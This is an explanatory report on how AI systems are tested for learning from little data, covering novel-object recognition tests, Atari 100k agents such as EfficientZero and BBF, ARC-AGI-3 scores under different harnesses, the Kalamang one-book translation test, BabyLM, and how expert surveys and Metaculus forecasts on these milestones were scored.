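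NVRD's results may not apply to today's models. The two commercial models it tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2024 and 2025, and the three open ones have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results on new species suggest that at least some newer models make fewer false matches. GPT-6.1 Terra's balanced accuracy of 97.5% against distant relatives means that it wrongly accepted at most 5% of them.

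When Tür and colleagues checked 100 of the more complex picture edits by hand, they found 18 faulty, for example because removing one part had added another. There is also no correct answer to whether a half-melted "blomwich" is still a blomwich, so the human ratings can't serve as an accuracy baseline. The same is true of the ratings for Morgenstern and colleagues' invented shapes.

### Other ways to test for the unknown

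Several other recent tests use unfamiliar things without giving an example picture. In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) placed 64 computer-generated objects in realistic rooms alongside familiar toys and asked models questions like "Where is the dax?" A child who sees a duck and an unfamiliar object, and knows what a duck is, will usually decide that "dax" means the unfamiliar object. Carey and Bartlett's nursery teacher relied on the same kind of inference when she asked for the tray that wasn't red. The seven models tested, including Gemini 2.0, showed only a weak tendency to make this inference, and they did much worse when the scene was slightly more complex. When a room contained two unknown objects, a sentence about where things stood helped some models choose between them. These models, like those in NVRD, are now old.

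*TerraIncognita* tests whether a model reports when it can't identify a species. It has pictures of 100 rare insects, mostly from light traps in Central and South America, and 100 better-known ones. The paper uses "novel" for a species if a model has almost certainly seen few or no labelled pictures of it, so some of the insects may have had scientific names for years.

The 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, correctly declined to name a species for 55% to 88% of the rare insects. Claude 3 Opus had the highest rate, but it also never named a species for the common insects, so it had apparently not learned to tell the two groups apart. Its average across the two groups was 44%, below the 50% expected from random choice. GPT-4.1 declined on 55% of the rare insects and named a species for 61% of the common ones, an average of 58%, but the species it named were almost always wrong. Any test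 of whether a model can say "I don't know" also needs familiar items, because otherwise a model can pass by never giving an answer.

Li and Peng (2026), in *FIKA-Bench*, looked for things that models don't know by keeping pictures that models got wrong. They started with pictures of aircraft, cars, dogs, flowers and food from public datasets, added museum objects, landmarks and volunteers' own photographs, and filtered the public pictures using two recent models' mistakes. The final test has 311 questions, and the best system answered 25.1% correctly. The score is low partly because the test favours pictures that models get wrong. Failure also doesn't show that a class was missing from a model's training, since the model may have seen it often and still confuse it with a similar class.

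Choosing pictures because a model got them wrong also picks up pictures with bad labels. Li and Peng had to correct 257 labels among 353 pictures from the older datasets that had passed the earlier filters, mostly because the labels were ambiguous or not specific enough. The aircraft labels, for example, did not distinguish between two variants of the Boeing 737-900. A platypus test built from a model's past mistakes will probably need as much checking.

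A test can also make only the link between picture and name new. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) gives arbitrary labels to four simple geometric shapes, shown in random colours, sizes and positions. A model can beat the guessing rate of 25% only by learning the labels from the examples in its prompt. This cleanly tests whether the model uses the examples at all, but every model already knows the shapes.

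Bonnen and colleagues' odd-one-out test is still the best source of human scores on unfamiliar objects. Each person answered 150 questions without feedback, and no object appeared twice, so people couldn't learn the objects during the test. VGGT, the model that matched people overall, was also less confident on the questions people more often got wrong. People got 63.0% right where the model was least confident and 92.5% where it was most confident. This is stronger evidence of similar perception than matching averages alone.

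## Low-data tests in games and languages

Tests in games and languages measure data in minutes of play, moves or words instead of pictures. Most Atari agents start with random weights, so the data limit covers everything they learn from. A language model given a grammar book has already been trained on much of the web, and the limit covers only the book. The same small limit is therefore far more demanding for the Atari agent.

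### From minutes to steps

An Atari console draws 60 frames a second. Researchers usually let an agent choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so each decision, or step, lasts a fifteenth of a second:

steps = minutes × 60 × 60 / 4 = minutes × 900

| Budget | Playing time | Frames | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-game milestone | Under 10 minutes | 36,000 | 9,000 |
| Atari milestone | 20 minutes | 72,000 | 18,000 |
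| Atari 100k benchmark | 111 minutes | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Deep Q-network | About 926 hours | 200 million | 50 million |

Some papers give budgets in frames and others in steps, so a reader who confuses them will be wrong by a factor of four.

Atari 100k, the standard low-data test, allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that this is roughly how long a professional games tester practised before setting the human reference scores. The Atari milestone allows less than a fifth of that time.

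### One score from 26 games

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Atari scores are normalised so that random button-pressing gets 0% and a professional tester gets 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference scores, which have stayed the same since the deep Q-network. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points and the tester scored 30.5. Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, scored 370.6, for a normalised score of (370.6 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 1,281%. In Alien, BBF scored 1,173 points and the tester scored 7,128, so BBF's normalised score was 14%.

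Researchers then have to summarise 26 such percentages. These figures come from Schwarzer and colleagues' comparison. The interquartile mean is the average of all runs except the best and worst quarters.

| Agent | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 105% | 50% | 29% | 9 of 26 |
| SR-SPR | 127% | 63% | 69% | 9 of 26 |
| EfficientZero | 195% | 102% | 112% | 14 of 26 |
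| BBF | 225% | 105% | 92% | 12 of 26 |

IRIS has a higher mean score than the human tester, but its median score is less than a third of the tester's. BBF scores higher than EfficientZero on both kinds of mean, but has a lower median and wins fewer games.

The mean is high because a few games have very low human scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) identifies Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that are easy for agents and inflate the average. Without those three, BBF's mean falls from 225% to 140%. Its median is halfway between its scores on Bank Heist (97%) and Freeway (86%).

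The Atari milestone requires wins in half the games, so the relevant column is the number of games won. This measure has its own weakness, because it counts a narrow loss the same as a heavy one. BBF needed 13 wins out of 26 and got 12. It lost Bank Heist by about 20 points out of 753, and slightly better play there would have taken it to half.

### How an agent learns from two hours of play

Ordinary game-playing agents learn slowly because the score gives them little information. An agent may make hundreds of moves before it gains a point, and it must then learn which of them helped. Low-data agents learn more from each step by learning to predict the game or by training on the same experience many times.

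EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced, was the first to pass the human reference on average with two hours of play. It builds on an earlier agent called MuZero and works like this:

1. One network turns the current screen into a compact list of numbers, the state.
2. A second network predicts the next state, and the reward, for any action the agent might take.
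3. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to explore a tree of imagined futures, spending most of its effort on the promising branches.
4. The agent then trains its networks to prefer the moves that the search favoured, so that later searches start from better guesses.

MuZero did poorly with only two hours of data, so Ye and colleagues made three changes to it. In the first, after each real move, the agent compares the state it predicted with the state computed from the actual next screen. This gives the prediction network hundreds of numbers to learn from, whereas the reward is only one.

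Second, EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. If a Pong player stands still while the ball flies past, the player is clearly about to lose a point, but it is hard to tell on exactly which frame. Third, the agent uses its current model to re-estimate how well situations stored early in training should have turned out, because the moves that followed came from a much weaker player.

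BBF directly estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, without using search, and it reuses stored play heavily. The deep Q-network updated its weights once every four steps, while BBF updates them eight times on every step. With batches of the same size, BBF goes over each stored moment about 250 times, compared with eight for the deep Q-network.

So much repetition would normally make a network memorise its early experience. BBF avoids this by partly resetting its network after every 40,000 updates, or about five and a half minutes of play. It replaces the weights in the last layers with random ones and moves those in the earlier layers halfway towards random values, then relearns from everything it has stored. BBF also learns to predict its own future states, much as EfficientZero does, and its scores dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this part.

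BBF takes ten hours on half of a data-centre graphics card to process its 111 minutes of play.

Later agents have improved on some of these results, but by less than progress in the rest of AI might suggest. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, a successor to EfficientZero that still searches before each move, as the best Atari 100k agent of the time. Among agents that learn a world model but don't search, *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a mean of 162% and a median of 77%, and *Simulus* (2025) reports a median of 98%. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model that learns all the games and reaches 110%, close to the 114% of STORM, which learns each game separately.

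Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF, each with its own store of experience, and averaged their estimates. To save computing, they ran everything with two updates per step instead of eight. The interquartile mean rose from 84% for one BBF to 96% for the five combined, which took about eight times as much computing. A single network of about the same total size got 72%, so the gain did not come from size alone.

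Scores in some games have hardly improved. In Alien, the human tester scored 7,128. EfficientZero scored 809 in 2021, BBF scored 1,173 in 2023, and the agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 1,183.

### Has anything met the 20-minute milestone?

None of these results meets the milestone, which requires a comparison with human novices after 20 minutes. All the scores come after 111 minutes and are measured against a professional tester with two hours of practice.

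Agents would certainly score lower after 20 minutes, which would make the milestone harder, but novices would probably score below the tester in most games, which would make it easier. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest comparing agents after 20,000 steps, which is 22 minutes, but they compare them with each other and give no human figure for that point.

In the game Frostbite, two people scored higher after about five minutes of practice than the programs BBF and EfficientZero did after 111 minutes. Human scores after such short practice are rare. These come from Lake and colleagues, two of whom played the game. One scored 3,520 points after about five minutes and 7,810 after 15. The other scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. The professional's average was 4,335. After 111 minutes, BBF had reached 2,385 and EfficientZero 296.

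Both researchers did better after five minutes than either agent did after nearly two hours, so the gap in learning speed was large in this game. But the scores come from single sessions, and two researchers playing a game they wanted to write about are not typical novices.

The choice of games also affects the results. Atari 100k leaves out games that need long exploration or memory, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that the 29 other games in the usual collection of 55 were considerably harder for BBF. A system could therefore outscore humans on half of the 26 Atari 100k games but on well under half of the full 55.

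A direct test would be fairly cheap. If 20 novices each played all 55 games, with 20 minutes of practice and five minutes of scored play per game, the human baseline would take about 460 hours of paid time.

### Players that have read the manual

Agents built on language models may need much less practice, because they don't start from nothing. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes a short program that plays the game, then revises it based on the results. Its programs beat PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on all six Atari games tested, and needed far fewer steps than the 100,000 PPO was trained on. In Pong, the program scored +18, compared with the human tester's average of 14.6 and a perfect score of 21. *Learning Beyond Gradients* explains that this can be so quick because one good edit to the code can change the whole strategy at once, while a neural network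 has to change gradually.

Some models can play video games to a limited extent without practice. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes GPT-4o playing seven Atari games that are hard because rewards are rare. In Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris, it did about as well as, or better than, a conventional agent trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. GPT-4o reasoned well about what to do but carried out its plans poorly.

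The Atari milestone allows "no game-specific knowledge", so a strict judge would reject these systems. Pong and Breakout have been discussed so widely that a web-trained model's data probably included their manuals, strategy guides and source code, along with papers on how to make computers play them. *TextAtari* (2025) supplies such knowledge openly, giving the agent a summary of the game's manual in one condition and a record of expert play in another. Both plainly violate the milestone's wording. A model that learned the manual's contents during pretraining has the same advantage, even if the prompt doesn't include them.

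A lenient judge could reply that the clause was meant to stop programmers from building in rules for particular games, and that people also bring knowledge to a new game. A novice already knows that balls bounce and that falling off a ledge is bad. But those facts apply to many games, whereas the fact that ghosts turn blue after Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pellet is specific to her game.

As with the platypus, the tester can check for prior knowledge of a game by asking the system about it before it plays. If the model can list the controls, the scoring and the best strategy from the title or a single screenshot, it already has game-specific knowledge. Disguising the game with new graphics or reversed controls helps somewhat, but the model may still recognise the layout, so a newly made game is better.

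### Unfamiliar games, scored by actions

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) compared how people and an agent called EMPA learned 90 simple new games. EMPA forms explicit theories of how the objects in a game behave and chooses actions that test them. On 79 games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, sometimes better and sometimes worse. That was a big improvement on the conventional agents in the comparison, which could need a thousand times as much experience. Still, a factor of ten is a loose definition of "human-level".

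The main current test is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The Foundation set up a small studio to make 135 new puzzle games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games advance only when the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

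The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Thinking is free, and so is anything else that doesn't change the game. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline's number of actions and *a* the AI's:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% for the level and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In practice, the testers stop an AI that uses more than five times the human median. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so playing the early levels well can't make up for failing later ones.

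Because the ratio is squared, an AI that finishes a game slowly can score lower than one that gets stuck partway. In a game with five levels, an AI that solves the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. An AI that solves all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Readers who want to know whether a system can finish unfamiliar games also need the completion rate.

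Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

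The testers were reasonably motivated. They got at least $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and the Foundation excluded a small number who rushed through. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. This is close to the time allowed in the random-game milestone, so ARC-AGI-3 is the best available evidence on that milestone.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

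When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, two models had passed 70% on the standard setup, and one had reached 100% on an adapted setup.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
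| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard score for Fable in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) and quoted ARC Prize's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model. Its 97.7% for Fable presumably comes from the adapted setup, since it is far above 79%.

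The setups differ in what the model can remember. A model playing one of these games gets a new request for every move, and software called a harness controls what each request includes. ARC Prize defines the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer.

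OpenAI's researchers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. On the next move, the model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plan behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

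According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. The headline's comparison is also weak because the two scores come from different games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is an official ARC Prize score, and official scores never come from the public games.

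ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard setup and the adapted one. The order of two models can depend on the setup. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the standard setup but trails it slightly on the adapted one. A headline with only one number can therefore be very misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made this point about the 99.9% figure.

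The adapted setup seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. Letting a model keep its own reasoning also gives it no extra experience of the game, so the data budget stays the same. The standard setup measures a narrower ability, how well a model copes when it can keep only what it writes down. GPT-6 Astra's scores fit this reading. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed, and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted setup.

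When a harness has built-in strategies, a person has done part of the learning. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such harness that Duke University researchers wrote after seeing a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game and stayed at 0% in another.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after machines could solve the games. By November, even the standard scores of 70% and 79% were well above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and the models achieved them on harder games.

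None of the low-data milestones limits cost, and the 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

These results nearly meet the random-game milestone for one kind of game. The games were new, the players had about as much experience as a novice gets in ten minutes, and the best models did better than typical people. But a randomly chosen computer game would often need fast reactions and might have chance events, a story or an enormous map. ARC Prize itself describes its games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. That is encouraging, but it is a single run without a human comparison, and the model had probably read a great deal about the first Slay the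 Spire.

Developers may also have trained models on their own imitations of ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation suspects something similar happened with its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. The random-game milestone allows training on other games, so this training wouldn't disqualify a model, but it would make the games less new to it.

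The number of actions a player takes is also weak evidence of how the player learned. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that a model can match people's efficiency without forming the same ideas or revising the same guesses. This doesn't affect whether the model has met a performance milestone, but it matters for predicting how the model will do in a different kind of game.

### Kalamang, a language from one book

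Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used it to create a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model has to translate sentences between Kalamang and English using a set of study materials. *Cartridges* (2025) lists these as a complete grammar written by a linguist, a word list with English meanings, and 375 Kalamang sentences with translations. Because the book is long, there are also shorter versions of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

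Tanzer and colleagues scored translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 into Kalamang. The best models of 2023 scored 44.7 and 45.8, respectively. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same content.

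This human baseline comes from one person using the book. Another reader might score ten points higher or lower, so a model that beats this person's score may not match people in general.

The score also has problems. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) looks closely at some sample translations and notes, for example, that a model lost points for writing "He/She" where the reference had chosen one, although Kalamang pronouns don't show gender. The research team had no Kalamang speaker, so it could examine only translations into English this way.

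The same study separated the book's example sentences from its explanations. In the samples, the examples improved the models' grammar more than the explanations did. A model given only the explanations got some words right but lost the meaning of the sentence. So the models seem to learn the language mostly by imitating translated sentences, and saying they "learned from a grammar book" probably overstates how well they understand grammar.

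That finding is useful for judging the new-language milestone, which provides no grammar, only one document in both languages. The Kalamang test is easier in that a linguist has already worked out the rules and a word list gives the meanings. But if models learn mostly from the translated sentences, lacking the grammar and word list may hurt a model less than it would hurt a person. The milestone also avoids the problem of unknown vocabulary by requiring that every word to be translated appear in the document.

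The milestone requires a machine to match a team of experts, which is a much tougher standard than the single reader behind the Kalamang baseline. Experienced field linguists with one bilingual document would probably get more out of it than that reader got out of the Kalamang book, so matching the baseline is not enough to meet the milestone. A closer test would give both sides the same bilingual document and nothing else, and have fluent speakers mark the results.

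The grammar book used in the Kalamang test has been available for years, so a current model may well have read it during pretraining. A tester can check by asking for translations without supplying the book. *SIEVE* (2026) still uses the test, with the 50,000-token version of the book, but withholds sample questions to keep them out of training data.

### BabyLM, a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, which started in 2023, limits a model's pretraining, whereas the Kalamang test limits what a model may read about one language after unlimited pretraining. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) invite researchers to train language models on under 100 million words or, in a harder track, under 10 million. Large language models typically train on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times the larger budget.

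The larger budget is roughly the number of words a child hears by age 12, or about 23,000 a day. At that rate, a child would hear 10 million words in around 14 months. Children differ a lot in how much people talk to them, so these are convenient round figures rather than measurements of a typical child.

According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the data in the first English BabyLM collections was developmentally plausible, meaning speech or text of the kind children encounter. The 2026 BabyLM challenge adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

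As with Atari, the rules limit data but not computing. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) says that a model may go through its text ten times. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words in total, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The model that won the harder track on ordinary language tasks in 2025 learns by filling in hidden words. The choice of which words to hide is adjusted during training, so the model gets different exercises from the same sentences on each pass.

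*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes an extra track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. If the larger model was trained on trillions of words, its corrections pass on some of what it learned from them, even though the small model's own training data stays within the limit. Parents pass on their experience too, so the arrangement isn't unreasonable, but anyone who quotes the result should count the larger model's training words separately.

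BLiMP, a typical test in the BabyLM challenge, gives a model two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. The challenge ranks models against each other, and in 2025 it had separate rankings for language tasks and for how closely the models resemble people. Winning shows that a training method is efficient, but showing that a model learns as well as a child would require giving the same questions to children of a known age. The challenge sets no pass mark based on children's scores.

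*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) also argues that when a model trains on as little text as BabyLM allows, what it learns depends heavily on its design, starting weights and training method, which researchers chose for engineering reasons. It also objects to treating a model of what children hear as a model of how adults process language. Both points limit what psychologists can learn from BabyLM. They matter less for a plain claim about low-data learning, which only needs to specify the word limit, the number of passes through the text, the test and the people whose performance the model should match.

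## How past forecasts about low-data learning were judged

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how many years it would take for each task on a list to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Some of those dates have passed, so people have begun to score the answers. Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, collected the median forecasts and judged which tasks AI systems had done by February 2023. The table lists the low-data tasks, with times in years after the survey.

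| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping unseen objects | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Platypus test | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | No |
| Atari, 20 minutes of play | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Go, with a human number of games | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | No |
| Random computer game | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |
| New language | 10 | 20 | 50 | No |

The typical respondent gave the platypus test a 10% chance by early 2021, a 50% chance by 2024 and a 90% chance by 2036. These figures come from a small sample. The survey had 352 respondents with four tasks each, and only about 44 people saw any one task. Some of them were instead asked how likely the task was to be feasible by a given year.

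Forecasts should agree whether people are asked to name a date or to give a probability for a set year, but often they don't. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the example of classifying images, apparently the grouping task. People asked for a date gave even odds for 2020, while those asked for a probability gave 50% for 2026. Levermore scored only the answers that named dates, because the earliest year in the probability questions was still three years away.

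### From "feasible" to "publicly done"

AI Impacts defines a task as "feasible" when a top lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe this, so Levermore asked whether an AI system had done the task and its developers had said so publicly. To allow for the year of work, Levermore counted only forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey, up to about February 2022, and gave labs until February 2023 to show results.

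The extra year allows for the time a lab needs, but not for the possibility that no lab is interested. For example, in 2016, researchers gave even odds that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players within four years. It hadn't done so by early 2023, perhaps mostly because no major lab had seriously tried.

Requiring results to be public also changes some verdicts. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the same analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore says GPT-4 probably met the milestone for writing a good high-school essay. The model seemed to have been fully developed by February 2023, but OpenAI hadn't released it, so Levermore left the milestone marked as not done. The essay was almost certainly feasible under the survey's definition. Levermore acknowledges that the count of completed tasks is probably too low for reasons like these.

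Levermore was right that nobody had publicly met the Atari milestone, but this is also weak evidence about what a well-funded lab could have done in a year. By the time of the verdict, EfficientZero had beaten the professional tester in 14 of 26 games, but after 111 minutes of play. The standard benchmark doesn't require researchers to stop at 20 minutes or recruit novices, so they had little reason to do either.

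The only standard for grouping unseen objects is the word "correctly", so anyone who counts the task as done must have accepted less than a perfect score. Levermore justifies the verdicts in a separate appendix and admits that they are somewhat subjective.

Alexander also graded the 32 tasks, reached the same verdicts on all six low-data ones, and dated success at the grouping task to 2021. The only disagreement across all 32 tasks was about the high-school essay, which Alexander counted as done in 2023.

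### How much one verdict can change the score

Levermore measured the accuracy of the forecasts with the Brier score:

average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the task was done and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done, and Levermore counted ten that were.

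To get a probability for the five-and-a-half-year mark, Levermore rounded down to the nearest forecast that respondents had given. The platypus test had a 10% chance at 4.5 years and a 50% chance at 8, so it counts as 10%, although a straight line between the two points would give about 21%. Each task then contributes one of two amounts, depending on the verdict:

| Task | Forecast used | Contribution if not done | Contribution if done |
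|---|---|---|---|
| Platypus test | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Grouping unseen objects | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Atari, 20 minutes of play | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Changing the verdict on grouping or Atari would not change the score. Changing it on the platypus test would raise the average over 32 tasks by 0.80 / 32, or 0.025. Two changes of that size would give the researchers a worse score than answering 50% for every task. A judge who allowed pretrained encoders and accepted a benchmark score in place of a human comparison might well have made one of those changes.

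The overall score is also a poor guide to how well researchers predict low-data learning. By the same rounding, they expected 1.4 of the six tasks in the first table to be done, and Levermore counted one. The two figures are close, but six tasks are far too few to show skill.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked the questions again in the summer of 2022, with only minor edits. Its questionnaire, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), still said that deep networks "often need hundreds of examples" and cited work on one-shot learning from 2015 and 2016. For the Atari task, it said that the original deep Q-network had beaten professional testers on 47% of games after hundreds of hours of play. It did not mention EfficientZero, which had done better the year before with under two hours of play, though on a smaller set of games. Respondents who didn't work on these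 topics could easily have thought that little had changed.

Alexander lists the median dates from both surveys:

| Task | Even odds by, 2016 survey | Even odds by, 2022 survey | Years away in 2016 | Years away in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping unseen objects | 2020–21 | 2025 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Platypus test | 2024 | 2027 | 8 | 5 |
| Atari, 20 minutes of play | 2021 | 2027 | 5 | 5 |
| Go, with a human number of games | 2024–25 | 2032 | 8.5 | 10 |
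| Random computer game | 2026 | 2032 | 10 | 10 |
| New language | 2036 | 2032 | 20 | 10 |

In 2022, respondents expected the Atari and random-game tasks to take as many more years as respondents had expected in 2016. The predicted date for the platypus test moved back by three years, which was also the median change across all 32 tasks. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, regardless of the current year. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so people repeating their earlier answers can't explain the stable numbers.

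Alexander also criticises the 2022 respondents for predicting things that had already happened. In the clearest case, their median forecast for an AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, although an AI had beaten champions in 2019. Alexander makes the same complaint about grouping unseen objects, which they forecast for 2025 but which was achieved in 2021. That case is weaker, because a respondent who took "correctly" to mean without mistakes could reasonably have thought nobody had done it yet.

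For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 250 estimates for each task. Respondents gave all six low-data tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Across the 32 repeated tasks, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, giving both forms of the question equal weight. Each 2023 date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Because these dates aren't medians, they are hard to compare with the figures above.

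The method used to combine survey answers can change a forecast date by many years. For an AI writing a bestselling novel, Levermore's median from the 2016 survey is 30 years, or 2046, while *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the 2016 forecast as 2059. A reader who compares a median from one survey with an averaged curve from another may mistake a difference in method for a change in opinion.

### Forecasting the miniImageNet record

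Starting in December 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus opened five versions of a question about the record one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet, the benchmark built from 100 ImageNet classes. Metaculus avoided words like "feasible" by asking for a number in each version, each time for a different date.

| Date | Does the title exclude extra data? | Community forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Result |
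|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | No | 84.3% | 83.1–86.0% | 84.8% |
| January 2022 | No | 84.7% | 83.7–85.9% | 84.8% |
| February 2023 | Yes | 89.3% | – | 86.1% |
| December 2024 | No | 88.1% | 86.6–89.8% | 86.1% |
| December 2026 | Yes | 90.5% | – | Due 13 December 2026 |

The forecasts for June 2021 and January 2022 were within about half a point of the result. Forecasting closed only four and ten months before those dates, respectively, and the record did not change between the two dates. The two forecasts made further ahead were too high. Metaculus recorded a result for February 2023 about three points below the forecast, and the result for December 2024 fell just below the middle half of the forecast distribution.

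The forecast for December 2024 is lower than the one for February 2023, even though a record can't go down. This is probably because forecasting for February 2023 ended in April 2021, while people could change their forecasts for December 2024 until March 2023. By then, they had seen two years of slow progress.

These misses differ from the general pattern on the site. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reviewed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved and found that forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. MiniImageNet was probably different because the largest gains came from pretraining on outside data, which the February 2023 question's rules excluded.

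### What counts as extra data

By the end of 2024, two teams had published one-shot scores far above the recorded result of 86.1%. Hu and colleagues reached 95.3% in 2022 and Fifty and colleagues reached 96.2% in 2023, both with encoders pretrained on images from outside miniImageNet. The title of the February 2023 question excluded such systems with the words "amongst models not trained on extra data". The title of the December 2024 question has no such words, but Metaculus resolved it to the same figure, 86.11%. That result makes sense only if pretrained systems didn't count there either. Anyone who read only the December 2024 title and the result would wrongly conclude that no system had passed 87%.

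Excluding extra data makes sense because it keeps the test classes new to the system, but "extra data" needs a definition. Hu and colleagues, for instance, used unlabelled ImageNet photographs, and someone might argue that only labelled images should count as training data for a classification test. In a question about language models in the same competition, forecasters struggled to find the current record because the usual leaderboard included models that a similar restriction in the question's rules excluded.

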